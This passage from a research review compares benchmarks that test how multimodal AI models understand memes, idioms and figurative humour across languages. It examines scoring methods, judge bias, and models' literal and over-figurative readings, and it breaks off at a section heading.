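Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded with 76.7% of the English memes and 49.9% of the Chinese ones. Its visual score was only 4.9 points lower on the Chinese memes, but its identity score was 20.2 points lower and its knowledge score 22.2 points lower. It could evidently read and describe the Chinese memes, but more often did not know their references.

It would be wrong to conclude that the language causes the difference. The two sets come from different websites and cover different subjects. Anime, comics and games account for 59% of the Chinese memes and 36% of the English ones, and almost every model did worse on that category. Comparing only those memes shrinks the gap:

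| | Gap between English and Chinese, all memes | Gap within anime, comics and games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 points | 17.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 points | 17.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14.2 points | 5.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.6 points | −2.0 points |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, about two thirds of the gap disappears, and GPT-5.6 Luna does slightly better on the Chinese memes. Even the remaining gap has several possible causes. For example, Bilibili users may choose more obscure references than Reddit users do.

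The language of a meme also doesn't determine which culture it draws on. One Chinese meme, about having nothing to hold on a bus, shows feet glowing with blue light. The feet are from the Japanese series *Naruto*, whose ninjas use an inner energy called chakra to stick to walls. An English-speaking fan of the series would need only a translation of the caption to understand the joke.

### The model that helped to make the test

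Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in this study, but it also converted the human explanations into the four-part annotations and was one of the two model judges. It might have favoured answers that resemble its own, or written checklists full of the points it tends to mention. The other judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and an answer had to pass both.

Wang and colleagues checked the marking by having two people mark 150 of the models' answers by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. On success, the two people agreed with each other at 0.84. After they had settled their differences, Gemini agreed with them at 0.78, GPT-5.1 at 0.74 and the two judges combined at 0.81.

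They also ranked the 26 models using each judge's scores alone. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in both. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, it scored 72.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.1%, so Gemini's lead doesn't depend on it marking its own answers.

The gap between the visual and knowledge scores depends on the judge. When Gemini alone marks the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the visual score is 93.5% and the knowledge score 70.3%, a gap of 23 points. When GPT-5.1 alone marks the same answers, the scores are 95.6% and 85.7%, a gap of only 10 points. The larger gap is slightly better supported, because Gemini's agreement with human markers on knowledge was 0.79 and GPT-5.1's was 0.75. With either judge, all 26 models covered visible content better than knowledge, so that finding is much safer than the figure of 22.6.

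Neither check covers Gemini's work on the annotations. To test the human explanations behind the annotations, two people wrote their own for 150 memes without seeing the originals. A third person found 98% of the originals fully or partly compatible with the new ones. This supports the explanations, though another model might have drawn different checklist items from them. The best evidence against a strong bias is that the people who wrote the new explanations scored 83% on those checklists, well above Gemini.

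### Looking up the names first

If models mainly lack background knowledge, supplying it should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method called KAR, for Knowledge-Aware Retrieval, which finds out who or what is in the meme before it searches the web:

1. The model copies out the text in the meme, sums up the picture in a short phrase, guesses names and suggests web searches.
2. A program compares the text, the phrase and the more confident guesses with CultureBase, a collection of about 5,000 characters and other cultural references. The entries come from Moegirl, a Chinese encyclopedia of anime culture, and Know Your Meme, an English catalogue. The program keeps up to five close matches, so it can find the right character even if the model guessed wrongly.
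3. The program searches the web for the matches, using queries such as the character's name and source followed by "meme origin", and for the model's own suggestions. It makes at most five searches.
4. The model receives the meme again with the search results and writes its explanation.

Wang and colleagues compared this with two simpler kinds of help: prompting the model to think aloud step by step, and searching the web without CultureBase. The table gives the success rates of the four models they examined most closely.

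| | No help | Step-by-step prompt | Web search | Names first, then web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 60.4% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 47.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 37.8% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 14.5% | 11.4% | 17.7% | 19.7% |

Looking up the names first raised success by 3.6 to 7.4 points and worked better than an ordinary search for all four models. Identity and knowledge scores both rose. The gains are modest for a method that can search the web, and Gemini still scored about 19 points below the two people.

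The step-by-step prompt gave no consistent gain over the standard prompt, but this is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps. The standard prompt already told the models to analyse the image "step-by-step" and listed four steps that match the four checklists, so the test compared two kinds of step-by-step instruction.

Visual scores fell by 0.2 to 9.0 points with both kinds of search. Wang and colleagues looked at answers that had become worse and suggest that the search results crowded out details of the image. This fits the 9.0-point drop for Qwen3-VL-235B, but not the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5. Those two models' visual scores fell more with the step-by-step prompt, which added no search results, than with the name lookup.

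The net gains also hide many changes in both directions. With the names looked up, Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 26.5% of its failures and spoiled 11.5% of its successes. As shares of all the memes, that is

0.265 × 39.7% = 10.5% gained, and 0.115 × 60.3% = 6.9% lost.

Most of the loss may be due to chance rather than the search. The step-by-step prompt gave Gemini no new information, yet 6.5% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 6.3% from right to wrong. Each model answered each meme only once, and Gemini's answers vary between attempts. Compared with that prompt, the search corrected about four percentage points more answers and spoiled hardly any more.

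### Questions that give the knowledge away

*M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026) seems to contradict MemeBench. It tested eight open models on 609 multiple-choice questions about 307 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. The questions cover ten aspects of a meme, including its text, its emotion, the background knowledge it assumes and whether it is toxic. Total scores ranged from 13.2% for BLIP-2, an early model that did worse than guessing, to 86.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Several of the best models answered all or nearly all of the questions about background knowledge correctly, but they were weaker on toxicity and on what the maker intended.

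The difference is mainly in the questions. One asks what "the fresh prince" implies about Meghan Markle. The options are that she is an outsider in the royal family, a spy, too wealthy for the royals, or none of these. The question names the person in the picture, and the right answer is much more plausible than the others. In MemeBench, the model would have to supply the name and the background unprompted.

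A model also wrote the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B extracted facts from each meme and composed a question, a correct answer and three wrong ones. It could hardly write a question about a reference it had missed, so the memes with the most obscure references were unlikely to produce good questions about background knowledge. Fourteen people then checked the questions about toxicity and accepted both question and answer for only 307 of 1,000 memes. They accepted about 59% of a further sample on the other nine aspects. Only 35 of the final questions concern background knowledge.

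Qwen3-VL-8B was also one of the eight models tested. It scored 83.8%, so some of its answers differed from those it had written earlier and people had approved. The three Qwen models took the top three places, well ahead of Pixtral-12B at 70.3%, and may have benefited from questions written by a model in the same family.

M-QUEST's totals also call for caution. It reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86.6% on the toxicity questions and 94.7% on the others, but only 86.4% overall, which is impossible because an average cannot be lower than both scores. Its finding that toxicity is harder than the other aspects rests on larger differences, and is plausible because a question about toxicity requires a judgement about the whole meme. De Giorgis and colleagues used small open models, and newer ones have appeared since.

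### The post and the comments around a meme

Part of the background knowledge a meme assumes comes from its community, so the same meme can mean different things in different places. *MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a meme about knowing the difference between "stack" and "heap", which are two areas of a program's memory on a programming forum but two words for a pile elsewhere.

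MemeReaCon keeps that setting. It has 1,565 memes from five Reddit forums, two general and three about programming, British life and relationships. Each meme comes with the text of its post and the top-voted comment. Models must say whether the text explains the meme or the meme illustrates the text. They must also judge whether the comment supports the post and whether it is sincere, explain how the post, meme and comment connect, and state what the poster intended.

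Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the ten multimodal models tested. It correctly identified the relation between text and meme 83.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It scored 44.9% on stating the poster's intention. Zhao and colleagues present this as a steep fall from superficial to deep understanding.

However, the first figure is the share of right answers, while the second is a ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference sentence. Like ImageMet's captioning score, ROUGE-L is lower for correct answers that use different words. Zhao and colleagues don't give a human ROUGE-L score, so readers can't tell how far 44.9% is from a good result.

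Comparisons within one task are more useful, and they suggest that background knowledge affects performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the relation between text and meme correctly 86% to 88% of the time on the general and relationship forums, but 77.8% on the British forum and 72.3% on the programming forum. It also scored lowest on those two forums when stating the intention. Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

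No type of comment raised Gemini's score for identifying the intention, which was 83.2 without comments and fell to between 52 and 61 with sarcastic ones. The paper labels these figures ROUGE-L, but they don't match the 44.9 in its main results, so only the direction of the change is reliable. The models apparently took some sarcastic comments at face value, whereas a person would more likely use them as a clue to how the community took the joke.

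Zhao and colleagues also tested models with the picture or the text removed. On the task of explaining how post, meme and comment connect, one model's score fell 34.3 points without the picture and 12.1 without the post's text. In MemeCap, by contrast, MiniGPT4's score fell much more without the post's title than without the meme. The newer models evidently use the picture more, though the two tests used different measures.

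MemeReaCon concludes that smaller models depend more on having both parts, but its column headings appear to be wrong. The Qwen2.5-VL column starts from exactly the scores that the main results give for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the figures are Gemini's, the stronger model lost more when the picture was missing, which makes sense because it had been getting more out of the picture. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

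### Cultures in a comic

Some knowledge is shared by a country or people more than by an online community. On CII-Bench, models did worse on traditional Chinese culture than on other subjects. *Culture in a Frame* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of cultures with C3B, a benchmark of 2,220 comic images that covers 77 cultures. Models have to name the cultures in the background of a comic, pick out the objects that represent a culture, and say whether cultures conflict in the image. They also have to translate the dialogue of Japanese comics into five languages.

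The 11 open models did much worse than people. Song and colleagues grouped the images by how many cultures each contains and had three graduate students answer 100 questions at each level. The students named the background cultures correctly 92% of the time for images with one culture and 69% for those with four or five. The models averaged 48% and 26%. Qwen2.5-VL scored highest of the models on the whole set, at 53.7%. The models recognised Japan and Cambodia reliably but made many more mistakes with lesser-known cultures, such as those of Finland and Somalia.

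An image generator drew the comics for the recognition and conflict tasks, which weakens the last finding. A generator trained on few pictures of Somalia may draw something that nobody would recognise as Somali, and the model being tested would then be blamed for the generator's failure. Song and colleagues report students' scores by difficulty but not by culture, so their results can't show whether this happened.

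C3B also uses "conflict" in a narrow sense, for any image that shows two distinct cultures. In one example, the expected answers include that a kilt should not be in Australia and that an Australian surfer should not be in Brazil, although Australians do wear kilts and surfers do travel. The task tests whether a model associates objects with countries, which is part of getting a joke about a misplaced tourist, but not whether it can identify what is funny. Even the students specified the conflicts correctly only 35% to 60% of the time. The tested models are mostly from 2023 and 2024, and several have newer versions.

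### Dark humour in English and Arabic

Background knowledge also matters for moderation, because some jokes are offensive only to readers who work out what they imply. In one English joke, the speaker says his wife is like treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. The joke contains no insults or violent words, so the reader has to infer that he killed and buried her.

Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, call this kind of harm implicit, as opposed to explicit harm such as slurs or graphic images. Their benchmark has 3,701 English and 2,304 Arabic memes, as well as written jokes and videos. Seven native Arabic speakers fluent in English labelled every item. The models had to decide whether each joke was harmful.

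| Memes | Accuracy | Explicit harm caught | Implicit harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, English | 74.7% | 88.5% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 73.2% | 81.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Arabic | 60.6% | 47.4% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Arabic | 70.2% | 68.7% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 caught almost nine in ten of the explicitly harmful English memes but only half of the implicitly harmful ones. On the Arabic memes it missed more than half of both kinds. Because 66.5% of the Arabic memes are harmful, calling them all harmful would be more accurate than GPT-5.2 was. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat that figure. Its lead may be partly artificial, because Sharshar and colleagues counted a Gemini model's empty responses as "harmful", which would usually be right on this set. OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since.

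The English and Arabic memes are different sets, as are the two halves of MemeBench, and Sharshar and colleagues say the smaller number of Arabic examples is a complication. Models also did worse on Arabic in the written jokes, where they didn't have to read text out of an image. GPT-5.2 caught 71.9% of the implicit harm in the Arabic jokes, compared with 87.9% in the English ones.

A model may understand a joke even when it fails to flag the meme as harmful. The annotators were told to label a joke harmful if it touched on sensitive themes, such as religion or disability, in a way that could cause discomfort. The models' prompt for memes gave a narrower description of harm, which included hate, harassment, graphic violence and sexual content, and instructed them to pass benign jokes. A model could therefore understand the treasure joke and still judge it harmless. The models also wrote a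 short reason for each verdict, and checking those reasons against the intended meaning would show which jokes they misunderstood and which they understood but judged harmless.

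## Literal readings and over-readings

Someone who takes the treasure joke literally hears a man praising his wife, while someone who expects hidden meanings everywhere might find a murder in an ordinary anniversary card with a treasure map on it. A model also has to decide whether each image has a hidden meaning, because some pictures mean only what they show.

Literal bias is a model's tendency to prefer the reading that matches the depicted objects over the figurative one. Over-reading is the opposite error, finding metaphor, irony or sarcasm where the people who labelled the image found none. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which error is typical. Wei He measured a literal bias in eight models, using drawings of idioms. Zhou and colleagues found that all eight models they tested tended to over-read memes. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, was in both studies.

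### Two drawings of a night owl

"Night owl" can mean a bird that is active at night or a person who stays up late. Wei He's benchmark, DIVA, has drawings of both senses for 100 English phrases of this kind. All are noun compounds, phrases that work as a single noun. A model scores how well each drawing fits the phrase, and the signed bias is the difference between the two scores:

b = S(literal image) − S(idiomatic image)

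If b is positive, the model prefers the owl, and if it is negative, the model prefers the person. The gap is the absolute value of b, so it ignores direction. If b is +0.3 on one phrase and −0.3 on another, the average bias is zero, but the average gap is 0.3, which shows a strong preference both times.

For "night owl", the open model InternVL3-78B scored the literal drawing 0.92 and the idiomatic one 0.55, a difference (b) of 0.37. With simplified drawings of the same two senses, the scores were about 0.68 and 0.61, and b fell to 0.07.

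This example's gap of 0.37 is far from typical. InternVL3's gap averaged 0.138 over the whole benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.021, so 0.37 is eleven standard deviations above the average. The averages are a better guide to how the models behave.

The method for calculating S depends on the model. For an encoder such as EVA-CLIP, S measures how closely the vectors for the picture and the phrase point in the same direction. For an open model that writes text, S is the probability that it answers "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether the phrase fits the picture. These probabilities aren't available for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Wei He asked them to state their confidence from 0 to 100 and divided it by 100. A difference of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing on these three scales, so S is comparable only between models scored the same way.

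| Model | Source of the score | b, detailed drawings | b, schematic drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Vectors | +0.241 | +0.162 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | Vectors | +0.258 | +0.179 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | Vectors | +0.247 | +0.170 |
| InternVL3-78B | "Yes" or "No" | +0.131 | +0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | "Yes" or "No" | +0.138 | +0.081 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | "Yes" or "No" | +0.169 | +0.108 |
| GPT-5 | Stated confidence | +0.058 | +0.014 |
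| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stated confidence | +0.064 | +0.019 |

All eight models favoured literal readings of both detailed drawings and flat, schematic icons, though GPT-5 did so by only about six points on a 100-point confidence scale. Every model's preference was weaker for the icons. Wei He's explanation is that texture, lighting and background draw a model's attention to the objects, while a bare icon works more like a written symbol.

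### How much the literal lean proves

Without context, a literal reading of "night owl" is reasonable, since a picture of an owl at night fits the phrase well. Wei He deliberately chose the bare phrase and treats a bias near zero as ideal, because the prompt gives no reason to prefer either sense. But a model that couldn't tell whether either drawing fitted would also have a bias near zero.

People may also favour one reading. Three annotators rated how well 200 of the pictures expressed the idiomatic meaning, and the differences between their ratings correlated with the models' gaps at 0.64 to 0.73. They didn't rate how well each picture fitted the phrase in either sense, so the study can't show whether people are less literal than the models.

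To check accuracy directly, Wei He gave the models a short description of the intended sense and had them choose the matching picture from five (20% by chance). The two closed models averaged 78.5% with the detailed drawings and 91.3% with the schematic ones. The open models that write text rose from 61.8% to 74.2%, and the encoders from 42.3% to 58.7%. The schematic drawings evidently didn't reduce the bias by making the two senses harder to tell apart. However, this test doesn't require knowledge of the idiom, because the description supplies its meaning.

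The schematic drawings also differ from the detailed ones in more than detail, because part of the interpretation was done before the tested model saw them. An image generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image, made them from the originals, with instructions to identify the fundamental meaning of each picture and merge the elements into a single symbol. For instance, it was to turn a person watching a loud television into a symbol for "intense viewing". Annotators then picked the best of four candidates for each picture, or rejected all four if none kept the meaning, as happened with about a fifth of the first batches. Wei He acknowledges that the models may also be more familiar with flat icons.

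DIVA compares detailed cartoons with icons, although parts of the paper call the original images photorealistic. The originals come from AdMIRe, a contest for research teams described in *SemEval-2025 Task 1* (Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2025). The organisers made them with the image generator Midjourney in a consistent, cartoon-like style.

These pictures illustrate the meaning of a phrase, without a caption, a template or a person making a point, so they are not memes. DIVA shows that models tend to connect an idiom with its literal objects, which could hurt their performance on memes that play on idioms, but it does not estimate how often they misread memes.

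### When a sentence settles the meaning

AdMIRe itself is a better test of whether literal bias leads to errors, because each phrase comes in a sentence that makes its sense clear. For "bad apple", the five pictures include a group of children, a rotting apple, a sack of fresh apples and a halved peach as a distractor. A model that picks the rotting apple for a sentence about a troublemaker has made a mistake.

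The contest's teams ran into this problem repeatedly. One team reduced it by replacing idioms with plain synonyms before giving the model the pictures, so that "dirty money" became "illegal money". Pickard and colleagues suspect the problem comes from training on captioned images, because people rarely use idioms to caption photographs. They suggest that idioms for things people often photograph may be exceptions, and recommend asking an image generator for a "hen party".

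The best system picked the right picture for 83% of the 100 English phrases, many of which also appeared in the training data in their other sense. Twelve fluent speakers, who ranked pictures only for idioms they knew, averaged 71%, and their combined rankings also reached 83%. A system that carefully handles the bias towards literal readings can therefore do as well as a group of people, at least in English.

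The second edition covered 15 languages and left English out of the test. *MWE-2026 Shared Task* (Arslan, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning system, which combined GPT-5.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right picture 60% of the time. It was right on 67% of the literal sentences and 55% of the idiomatic ones. Six of the eight teams that used the pictures did better on literal sentences. One of these six also replaced idioms with synonyms, yet it scored 57% on literal sentences and 16% on idiomatic ones, below the 20% expected from guessing. Another team scored 13% on literal sentences and 47% on idiomatic ones, so a system can also favour idiomatic readings too much. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

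The tendency towards literal readings also depends on the language. In *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding*, Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues (2026) gave EVA-CLIP only a phrase and had it rank five pictures.

| Language | Literal picture first | Idiomatic picture first |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90.0% | 6.0% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 58.0% | 10.0% |
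| Chinese | 31.6% | 14.0% |
| Turkish | 23.2% | 14.3% |
| Ecuadorian Spanish | 23.4% | 37.5% |

The English result agrees with DIVA and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, since it is based only on which picture came first. The smaller leans in Chinese and Turkish are close to chance, so the encoder may have understood less of the phrases. Spanish may be the exception because some of its entries aren't really idioms. *Premio académico*, for example, means "academic prize", so a picture of its intended meaning also matches its words.

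### Idioms without pictures

Models often lean towards figurative readings when they see only text. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) asked models what idioms meant without giving any context, and offered the figurative and literal meanings as options. Figurative choices exceeded literal ones by 54.9 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 79.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Gemini always chose one of the two, it picked the figurative meaning about nine times in ten.

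The models still preferred the figurative meaning when a sentence or conversation made the literal one correct. Across 18 languages and dialects, GPT-5.2 was right on 91% of the figurative uses and 53% of the literal ones, and Gemini on 96% and 51%. Native speakers averaged 94% over both kinds on a sample from nine of the languages. The answer options may explain part of the models' shortfall, because Almheiri and colleagues wrote them to suit the conversations and they sometimes fitted the literal sentences badly. The researchers name Japanese as the main case.

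Older language models also tended to read literal uses of English expressions as figurative. In *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024) collected literal and figurative sentences for 402 expressions, keeping the wording of each expression the same. They counted an expression as solved in one sense only if a model correctly labelled every sentence that used it in that sense. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 83% of the expressions in their figurative sense and 44% in their literal sense, and Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved 93% and 25%. The stronger models of the time were balanced, with GPT-4o at 69% and 71%.

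The difference between GPT-4o's balance and GPT-5.2's lean toward figurative readings may come from the wording of the question. Mi and colleagues asked whether the expression was literal or figurative, which presents both readings as possible. Almheiri and colleagues asked what the phrase meant, and the most familiar answer is the idiom's dictionary definition. The two studies also used different languages, so the wording is only a possible explanation.

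In AdMIRe, the team with the best overall system found that its language model classified too many phrases as idiomatic. When the team had the model first write examples of the phrase used literally, the model's accuracy at telling literal from idiomatic uses rose from 91.4% to 98.6%. The sentences were the same, so the model must already have had the information to classify most of those it had got wrong.

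### Plain memes with figurative labels

Over-reading is easiest to measure on memes that annotators considered plain. FigMemes, a dataset of political memes, has 495 of them in its test set of 1,542. The memes come from a 4chan board with a reputation for hateful and offensive posts. Three annotators, who were also the dataset's creators, looked for six figurative types, and the majority decided:

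- **Allusion**, a reference to a well-known person, event or work.
- **Exaggeration**.
- **Irony**, which includes sarcasm.
- **Anthropomorphism**, which gives human traits to animals or things, together with its reverse, which gives animal traits to people.
- **Metaphor**, which includes simile.
- **Contrast**, which sets two things against each other.

Most of the remaining memes have one label, and some have two or more. The whole test set averages 0.93 labels per meme.

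Zhou and colleagues took the largest model from each of the three families in their study, gave it the definitions of all six types and asked which ones applied. They tested each meme as a whole, its picture alone and its words alone. To remove the words from the picture, they used one program to find the text and another to fill in the background, then checked the results by hand. They left the word "meme" out of the prompt to avoid biasing the models towards the picture or the words.

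The number of labels a model assigned follows from its precision and recall. Gemma 3 27B found 87.5% of the annotators' 1,438 labels, and 24.4% of the labels it assigned were correct:

labels assigned = 0.875 × 1,438 ÷ 0.2444 ≈ 5,150

This is about 3.3 labels per meme. The table gives the same calculation for all three models.

| | Precision, whole meme | Recall, whole meme | Labels per meme, whole | Labels per meme, words removed | Labels per meme, picture removed |
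|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-32B | 24.6% | 83.5% | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.4% | 87.5% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 28.2% | 82.1% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The models assigned about three labels per meme, as many as someone would by tossing a coin for each type. They chose labels much better than chance, which would give a precision of about 16% and a recall of 50%. But they got between 56% and 65% of the yes-or-no decisions right, while a program that never assigned a label would get 84% right.

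The 495 plain memes show the bias most clearly. All three models gave most of them one to three labels and left very few unlabelled. They did better on these memes when they saw only the words or only the picture. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the usual meme format, a picture with words on it, prompts models to find figurative meaning. Another possible reason is that a whole meme contains more material in which to find an allusion or a contrast.

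Some of the extra labels may be reasonable, since the annotators' agreement was modest, at 0.42, and a majority vote counts a meme as plain even if one of the three annotators found it ironic. But disagreement can hardly explain all of them. The annotators would have had to miss two labels for every one they recorded to justify Qwen's answers, and nearly three to justify Gemma's.

Over-reading was also not universal. In a separate test that asked about one figurative type at a time, the smallest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of only 9.1 for metaphor on FigMemes, so it must have answered "no" to nearly all the metaphorical memes. On the same question for MET-Meme, it scored 70.9, the highest of the eight models. The kind of meme can evidently change how often a model labels memes as metaphorical.

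### Do the words or the picture carry irony?

Zhou and colleagues again removed the words or the picture in the one-type-at-a-time test. The table gives the F1 scores of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had the best average of the eight models. It also gives the score for always answering "yes", calculated from the number of memes of each kind.

| | Always "yes" | Whole meme | Words removed | Picture removed |
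|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allusion | 51.7 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 53.8 |
| Exaggeration | 51.7 | 61.6 | 60.9 | 38.0 |
| Irony | 56.4 | 65.4 | 23.0 | 61.8 |
| Anthropomorphism | 34.6 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 16.9 |
| Metaphor | 53.6 | 61.8 | 41.6 | 30.5 |
| Contrast | 40.9 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 68.5 |
| Sarcasm (Memotion 2) | 63.4 | 62.8 | 42.9 | 60.3 |
| Metaphor (MET-Meme) | 66.7 | 70.6 | 50.5 | 55.6 |

On these figures, irony depends mainly on the words. The model's score fell from 65.4 to 23.0 without the words, but only to 61.8 without the picture. All eight models lost more on irony and sarcasm when the words were missing than when the picture was.

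The paper contradicts itself on this point. Its introduction says that irony and sarcasm depend heavily on the picture, and its discussion of the results says that removing the picture hurts irony more. Its conclusion says that the words matter more, which agrees with the results table if the caption labels the columns correctly. The scores for anthropomorphism suggest that it does. A reader usually has to see an animal to notice that it is behaving like a person, and the anthropomorphism score falls sharply in the column that the caption defines as having no picture.

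Qwen's score on metaphor fell by at least 15 points when either the picture or the text was missing, in both FigMemes and MET-Meme. This fits the hand count in MemeCap, where the largest group of metaphors depended on picture and text together.

The drops don't all show a loss of understanding. Even on whole memes, Qwen scored no better on sarcasm than it would have by always answering "yes", so its fall to 42.9 without the words mostly means that it answered "yes" less often. The same may be true of part of the drop for irony. The contrast results are better evidence of recognition, because Qwen stayed far above the "always yes" score in all three conditions.

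Comparing the models with a baseline that always answers "yes" also changes which type looks hardest. Zhou and colleagues report that models generally did best on contrast and much worse on anthropomorphism. But only 131 of the test memes contain anthropomorphism, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. Qwen beat the baseline by about 20 points on anthropomorphism, but by only 9 on irony and 8 on metaphor in FigMemes.

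### Explanations that overreach

Zhou and colleagues drew 30 memes from each of their three datasets for their human study of explanations. The two raters were the first author and a student in computational linguistics. They discussed the first 15 memes to align their standards, and their agreement over the whole set was high, at 0.79.

The explanations usually matched the label but often gave little evidence for it. An explanation might describe a meme as sarcastic without identifying the target of the sarcasm. Raters scored the explanations highest for covering the important words and lower for covering the important parts of the picture. Most models scored lowest on correctness, which measures whether the explanation gives the poster's intended meaning.

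Some errors came from the pressure to find something figurative. One meme uses the Success Kid template, a baby with a clenched fist who stands for small triumphs, with the words "Planning Like A Boss". The annotators considered it motivational, not sarcastic. Gemma 3 12B labelled it sarcastic on the grounds that the baby's determined expression contrasts with how chaotic planning often is, although nothing in the meme is chaotic.

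Other figurative readings began with a misperception. In one picture, a finger pushes up a cat's nose, opening the cat's mouth as if it were saying "A". Aya-Vision-32B took the finger for a gesture telling the cat to be quiet, called it a visual metaphor for silence, and concluded that the picture treated the cat like a person. This interpretation would have been reasonable if the finger had been making that gesture.

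The models that misread the meme about the $1,000 phone made a behavioural reasoning error, Zhou and colleagues' term for missing social or psychological irony. The glass meme shows a different problem. Pouring water into a glass is a familiar image for taking in knowledge, so the models could reach that interpretation from the objects alone, without noticing the spill.

A model can therefore over-read and stay too close to the depicted objects in the same answer. The question makes it look for a metaphor, and it picks one that the objects suggest. The model that compared coffee beans to a syringe in ImageMet made a similar mistake.

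### Why one model can make both errors

Qwen2.5-VL-32B leaned towards literal readings by 0.138 in DIVA but favoured figurative labels in Zhou and colleagues' study, which used a different task. In DIVA, the model had to judge whether a picture fitted a phrase, and a picture of an owl literally fits "night owl". Zhou and colleagues defined a figurative type in their prompt and asked whether the input contained it. People who ask such a question usually have reason to suspect that the answer is yes.

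The meme format also encourages over-reading. People mostly share memes to joke or make a point, and a model that has learned this from its training data will lean towards a figurative reading when a picture has words over it. More than two thirds of the memes in the FigMemes test set contain at least one type of figurative language, so a model that always predicted figurative language would usually be right, but it would be wrong about every meme without it.

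An open request to describe or caption an image gives no such hint. MemeCap asked models to write what the person posting a meme meant but didn't tell them to look for a metaphor, and they sometimes took the pictured objects literally. Training on captioned images may strengthen this tendency, as Pickard and colleagues suggest for idioms. The same model might then literally describe Tom the cat shaking hands with two kittens when asked for a caption, but find a metaphor in a plain photograph of a cat when asked whether there was one.

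This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it directly. DIVA has no memes, and Zhou and colleagues included a figurative question in every prompt. Even their alternative prompt, which asked for a score, named and defined the figurative type. A direct test would give a model the same set of plain and figurative memes under three instructions: to describe the image, to explain what the poster meant, and to say whether it contains a metaphor. If the question is responsible, the share of figurative readings should rise from the first instruction to the third for both plain and figurative memes.

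## How answers are scored and what the scores show

The wording of a question can push a model towards a literal or a figurative reading, and the grading method then determines how much credit the answer gets. *PunchBench* (Ouyang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a cartoon that shows how much the grading can matter. Batman is riding the subway, and the caption reads "She got it in the divorce." "It" is the Batmobile, and the joke is that a superhero has lost his car the way an ordinary husband might. One model said that Batman couldn't afford the car, perhaps because of a divorce. Another, prompted in three different ways, said that the settlement had included a lighthouse, a zoo and a Batman costume.

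### Six ways to grade one joke

| Method | What earns marks on the Batman cartoon | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Answering "yes" when asked if there is a joke | Whether the model knows what the joke is |
| Multiple choice | Picking the right explanation from a list | Whether the model could have found it unaided |
| Overlap with a reference text | Wording close to one person's explanation | Right answers in other words, wrong answers in the same words |
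| Human rating | Convincing a reader | Errors that fluent writing hides, and differences too small for a few raters to settle |
| Checklist | Mentioning the lost car and the divorce | Inventions that no item covers |
| Model judge | Satisfying another model that holds the reference or checklist | Whatever the judge misreads |

Overlap is the easiest of these to fool. ROUGE-L, the score MemeReaCon used, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order:

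ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "Batman takes the subway because his ex-wife got the Batmobile", which has ten words. The answer "Batman takes the subway because he cannot afford the Batmobile" also has ten and shares seven of them, so it scores (2 × 7) ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.70. "She kept his car in the divorce" has seven words and shares only "his" and "the", so it scores (2 × 2) ÷ (7 + 10) = 0.24. The wrong answer gets about three times the score of the right one. Comparing vectors instead of words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as ImageMet's caption scores showed.

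A model judge can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently, but its scale may differ from a person's. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a benchmark of South Asian memes in English, Bengali and Hindi, had both a model and people rate the same systems' explanations. When the systems saw only the meme, the judge put GPT-5 Mini about one point ahead of GPT-5 Nano, averaged over three criteria, while the human raters put it a quarter of a point ahead. Judge and raters agreed that both systems improved when given background information. The judge was therefore more reliable for ranking the systems than for measuring the gap between them. On a vector measure of overlap, open models with only two and four billion parameters beat several closed ones on the English memes.

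### PunchBench: the same joke in other words

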